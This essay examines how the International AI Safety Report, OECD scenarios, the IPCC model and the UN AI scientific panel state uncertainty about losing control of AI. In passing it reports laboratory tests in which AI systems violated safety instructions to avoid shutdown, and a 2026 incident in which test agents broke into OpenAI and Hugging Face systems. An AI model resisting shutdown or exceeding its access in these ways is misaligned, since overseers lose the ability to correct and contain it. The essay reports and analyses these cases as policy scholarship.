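The new wording on likelihood is less informative. An expert who puts the chance of losing control at 2% and one who puts it at 60% would have been in different groups in 2025, but now belong to the same group because both could think loss of control likely enough to merit attention. The 2023 discussion paper also described two camps, "very low" and "a real possibility", and was similarly unclear about what they meant. Without a time period, readers also can't tell whether the experts disagree about this decade or this century.

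The third condition is an improvement. It covers how critical the systems around an AI model are, what resources the model can reach and what its operators permit it to do. A government could restrict AI agents in power grids or financial systems without first settling how likely the agents are to turn against their operators, although it would give up some of the benefits of using them there.

The 2026 edition cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. Judging by their titles, two of those four are reviews of sceptical arguments. These counts reflect choices about what to cite and don't measure how many experts hold each view. The edition also cites two surveys of expert opinion, by Field (2025) and by Grace and colleagues (2024), to show that experts disagree, but it includes none of their figures on loss of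 control.

### The OECD scenarios

The 2026 edition uses scenarios for the pace of AI progress from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that researches economic policy. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (OECD, 2026) defines categories of capability using a trial version of the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. It then uses these categories to build four scenarios, with variations on each, drawing on experts and published evidence.

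| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs much human support | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer but cannot robustly learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
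| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and works towards broad goals by itself | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and do not estimate how likely each one is. The experts had little confidence that they could predict the outcome, according to a Northlines news article about the OECD paper.

Probabilities would suit the OECD's four scenarios better than the five from the UK Government Office for Science. The British scenarios combine several uncertainties and leave out most of the possible combinations. The OECD's scenarios are steps on a single scale and cover almost the whole range from no progress to very fast progress. Experts could divide 100 points among them, and readers could see the spread of answers alongside the narratives.

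One of the four scenarios, "Progress stalls", is already out of date. In it, gains end after 2025 and capabilities stay largely unchanged. Anthropic's 3-SAT result of October 2026, for which a model found the core of the algorithm by itself, exceeds that level. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

### Should the report count opinions?

The report describes "some" experts as finding loss of control implausible and "others" as thinking it merits attention, so a minister reading it cannot tell whether the split is even or 95 to 5. It also gives the two positions similar space, whether or not their evidence is equally good. Bengio partly anticipated this second problem in 2024, when he wrote that the next edition should be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were. The 2025 edition did this for some of the experiments and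 mathematical models, but not for the positions as a whole.

The best defence of the report's choice not to count expert opinions is that the result would depend on who was asked. Nobody has a register of experts on loss of control. A survey of machine-learning researchers would cover people who build AI systems, many of whom may never have studied the question, while a survey of AI safety researchers would cover people who chose their field partly because the risk worried them. A majority in either group could also be wrong.

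A pilot study in the 2026 edition shows how much a forecast can depend on which group makes it. Researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

This supports publishing each group's results separately, along with the question and the sample. It is a weak reason for publishing no numbers, especially as the writers already indicate how common a view is with words such as "many" and "broad consensus". Bengio and colleagues also want institutions to act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of risks, which is hard without some indication of likelihood.

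In the pilot study, forecasters also gave estimates assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects, and the figure rose to 18%. This must refer to the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20%. Much of the superforecasters' doubt was apparently about whether AI would become that capable, which later tests can check. However, the edition gives only medians for this study, not the sample size or range of answers. A median of 8% could mean that everyone answered close to 8%, or that a large minority answered 50%.

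## Proposals for an IPCC for AI, and the United Nations panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which inspired the International AI Safety Report, is also the model for several proposals for a permanent international body on AI. The United Nations created such a body in 2025. Advocates mostly want a body with the IPCC's authority with governments, but the IPCC's methods are also relevant because it uses probabilities much more than most official assessments of AI do.

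### How the IPCC works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature and write long reports, which other experts and governments review in draft. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors check that any new wording still agrees with the underlying chapters. A government that has approved a sentence this way will find it hard to dispute later.

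IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales, set out in a 2010 guidance note by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues. Confidence is a qualitative judgement with five levels, from very low to very high. Authors base it on their ratings of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high). They express likelihood as a probability when they can quantify the uncertainty in a finding.

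| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The IPCC's ranges overlap and leave no gaps, unlike the bands on the British intelligence yardstick. The two scales also define "likely" differently, so a British intelligence analyst would use it for an outcome with a 60% chance, but an IPCC author would not.

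Unless otherwise stated, a likelihood term implies high or very high confidence. Low-confidence findings belong in a report only if they concern something of major importance, and the report should give the reasons for including them. A finding about human extinction from AI would probably fall under this rule, since the evidence is limited and experts disagree.

### The dispute over probabilities for scenarios

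The IPCC estimates how likely different outcomes are under a given path of emissions. Its 2021 report put warming by the end of the century at 1.0 to 1.8 °C in the lowest of its five main scenarios and 3.3 to 5.7 °C in the highest, and called both ranges "very likely". A body that copied the IPCC would therefore still use probabilities. But the IPCC has not assigned probabilities to the scenarios themselves, which make a large difference to the projected warming. The best estimates for the lowest and highest scenarios are 3 °C apart, which is more than the width of either range.

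After the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities, climate researchers debated in *Nature* in 2001 whether it should have assigned them. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the projected effects were, and that readers would otherwise have to supply their own.

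Such guesses can differ widely, even between readers who believe they have assumed nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that warming in degrees is an emissions factor of 1, 2 or 3 multiplied by a climate factor of 1, 1.5 or 2. One reader treats the nine combinations as equally likely and, because two of them exceed 4 degrees, estimates a 22% chance of passing that level. Another reader sees only the range of results, from 1 to 6 degrees, treats every temperature in it as equally likely, and estimates a 40% chance.

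Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but that no such frequencies exist for the future of societies, economies and technologies, which scenarios describe. They feared that assigning probabilities to scenarios would replace an honest admission of uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

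The argument from frequencies is too broad, because it would also rule out most intelligence judgements and any probability for a single unprecedented event. A better reason for caution is that emissions depend on decisions by the governments that read the reports. If the IPCC called high emissions unlikely, governments might do less to cut them, which would make high emissions more likely. But this reason is weaker for a government that controls only a small part of the outcome. Britain produces about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so British planners can mostly treat other countries' choices as something to forecast. The same is true of AI, since the leading developers are American and Chinese.

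The IPCC has since moved slightly towards Schneider's position. Its 2021 report still assigned no likelihoods to scenarios in general, but noted that recent developments in energy had made the highest-emission scenarios improbable. GO-Science did something similar when it judged that the AI market would probably stay concentrated.

An AI panel could follow the same pattern and estimate, for example, the chance that AI agents evade monitoring if they reach a certain level of capability. It would have much less evidence than climate scientists, who can test their models against more than a century of temperature records. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control. Many of the panel's findings would start at low confidence, but readers would learn whether the cause was thin evidence or disagreement about good evidence.

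### The 2023 proposal

Two days after the British government published its discussion paper, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body inspired by the IPCC. Its seven authors included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

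The panel would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and the likely dates of technological milestones. It would track technical and policy solutions and help develop benchmarks where there were no agreed measures. Its members would come from around the world and from companies, universities, governments and civil society. It would cover only safety and security and would have no power to regulate or make policy. It would have stable funding to protect its independence.

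The IPCC assesses published research, whereas Suleyman and colleagues wanted companies to share detailed information with the panel if their intellectual property was protected. The panel could then know about models that outsiders had not seen, but readers could not check its confidential evidence. Some members would also judge the risks of their own employers' products. The proposal calls for analysis free of "commercial bias" but has no rule on conflicts of interest.

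It also aims at a scientific consensus without explaining what the panel should do if there isn't one. Consensus on dates for milestones would be hard to reach, since experts disagree even about whether human-level AI will ever arrive.

### Objections to an IPCC for AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, rejected the idea after Schmidt endorsed it at a forum in Washington. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel wrote that critics of the IPCC find its reports too pessimistic and think they give too little attention to uncertainty and positive trends. He also argued that international bodies encourage groupthink and marginalise sceptics. His colleague Jessica Melugin argued that global regulation rarely achieves its goals and sacrifices too much of the benefit of innovation.

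Melugin's argument is mainly about regulation. The panel proposed in 2023 would not regulate, though Schmidt wanted its information to serve as a basis for regulatory decisions. But an accurate assessment could also spare companies a rule by showing that a risk is small. Broughel complains about uncertainty, but the IPCC's two scales exist to make authors state it, and he gives no example of a finding that proved too pessimistic. The worry about groupthink is harder to dismiss, because scientists who must agree on a text have a reason to drop minority views, and a confidence rating does not show who disagreed or why.

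The IPCC's slow pace is a more practical problem. Each assessment takes six to seven years, as Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best AI score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. An AI panel on the IPCC's timetable would publish findings about models that had already been replaced. It could publish every year, but Oweke points out that the long cycle allows extensive review of drafts. Line-by-line approval by nearly 200 governments would also be hard to repeat annually.

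Approval matters because scientific rigour and political legitimacy can conflict. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, but that governments may ignore its findings if they have no involvement.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested a compromise. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would draft an annual report that included "all credible positions on an issue". A council of 40 elected member states would then approve it, if necessary by a two-thirds majority. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would also require a two-thirds majority.

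On a council of 40, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. Footnotes would show who objected, but no single state could block a sentence, as it can when everyone must agree. The Oxford plan would therefore be faster than the IPCC, but 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding against the experts' judgement. The experts would have less protection from a large majority than IPCC authors, who can resist changes that contradict their chapters.

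### What the United Nations created

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The idea came from a high-level body advising the Secretary-General, according to Minkara, who works for the UN in Washington.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

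The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and two of them are American despite their government's vote. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Neither the UN nor its member governments approve the findings. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a limited channel for government guidance, which richer countries fiercely opposed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The experts therefore have more independence than they would under the IPCC model or the Oxford plan, but no government has committed itself to the text.

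The UN panel is less independent of industry. Oweke found that four of its 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. The proposal by Morse and colleagues would have excluded them from its expert committee, but allowed up to three people with industry ties in each of the committee's working groups.

The founding resolution also did not specify the panel's working methods. After the vote in February, the British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures.

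The resolution's one firm limit is that the panel may not cover military AI. If the panel ever published a probability of catastrophe, it would therefore have to leave out some of the worst ways one could happen. The 2023 discussion paper named control over military systems as one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, and an arms race drives the GO-Science Take-Off scenario.

### The preliminary report

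The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report has no likelihood scale, confidence ratings or probability of catastrophe.

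One of the panel's main statements about loss of control is that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions. Bengio similarly said in a United Nations release that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Like Annex A's central sentence on existential risk, these statements are true whether the risk is tiny or large. The panel offers more evidence than Annex A could, including laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests are evidence of a worrying tendency, but they do not show how often it would lead to disaster.

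Other statements describe how a risk changes but not how large it is. The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people grant them more agency. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would fit this description, as would a rise from 10% to 30%, but a government might respond to the two very differently.

The UN panel has a mandate to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but its report gives no rival positions on loss of control. The International AI Safety Report does mention experts who find loss of control implausible. A disclaimer describes the UN report as "a broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and the report has no dissenting notes, so a reader cannot tell whether all 40 members accepted the warning about catastrophe. The overlap between the two reports is not independent confirmation, because the UN report repeatedly cites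 the International AI Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma, and Bengio helped to lead both.

A chapter on gaps gives examples of areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs and terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons. The chapter does not list loss of control as an example, although elsewhere the panel calls controlling increasingly capable agents an unsolved problem.

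A confidence scale would also have helped the panel's discussion of jobs. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel cites conflicting studies, which found job losses among young American workers but almost no effect in Denmark. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. This may be right, but the results could also differ because the studies examined different workers or used different methods. An IPCC author would have had to rate the evidence for the panel's explanation.

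### Numbers for productivity

The panel's chapter on the economy cites probabilistic forecasts from a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters about the United States. The economists' median forecast was productivity growth of 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI progresses rapidly. The main text describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to growth, but a footnote describes it as total growth, which would make AI's share smaller. Giving a separate forecast for rapid AI progress is close to the IPCC's practice of giving estimates for each scenario.

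The footnote adds that most of the disagreement was within scenarios. In other words, economists who imagined the same progress in AI still expected very different growth. Statisticians split the total variance of such forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenario averages

In an invented example, two scenarios are equally likely, and average forecast growth is 1% in one and 2% in the other. The variance between the scenarios is 0.25. If forecasts within each scenario have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the variance within scenarios is 2.25 and the total is 2.5. Knowing which scenario will occur would remove only a tenth of the total variance.

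This bears on the dispute between Schneider and his critics. Probabilities for scenarios are most useful where the scenarios account for most of the uncertainty, as emissions do for warming late in the century. They would help less with productivity, where economists would learn more by studying how companies and labour markets absorb AI. Nobody has published a similar breakdown of the uncertainty about loss of control, so it is unclear how much probabilities would help there.

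### The first thematic brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in September 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel said that it does not predict such an event, but also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

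The second half of this position is sound, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will fail to control later, more capable agents. Suppose also that operators had a 99% chance of stopping this year's agents if control will hold later, and a 90% chance if it will fail. Their success then lowers the chance of later failure only from 10% to about 9.2%. Operators were likely to stop this year's weaker agents in both cases, so their success is little evidence that people will control stronger ones.

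But the calculation needs a starting figure, and the panel does not provide one. A government that accepts all of the panel's reasoning could still start at 0.1% or at 40%. The starting figure would also depend on how loss of control is defined. The panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, while the 2026 International AI Safety Report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A brief episode could meet only the panel's definition, so the two definitions would need separate probabilities.

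Bengio said in the press release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. Since people still stopped the agents, the three conditions must be matters of degree, and having all three does not by itself make a catastrophe likely.

Critics also dispute what the incident shows. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a problem with the model, and they criticise the panel's "structural opacity". In its press release, the panel acknowledges that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and calls this the "default interpretation" of the incident, but it describes the agents' goals as the graver concern. Both explanations can be true, since poor security can give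 a misaligned agent its opportunity, but they point to different remedies. If poor security explains most of the danger, existing liability law and better network controls could remove much of it, whereas misaligned goals would require companies to change how they train their models.
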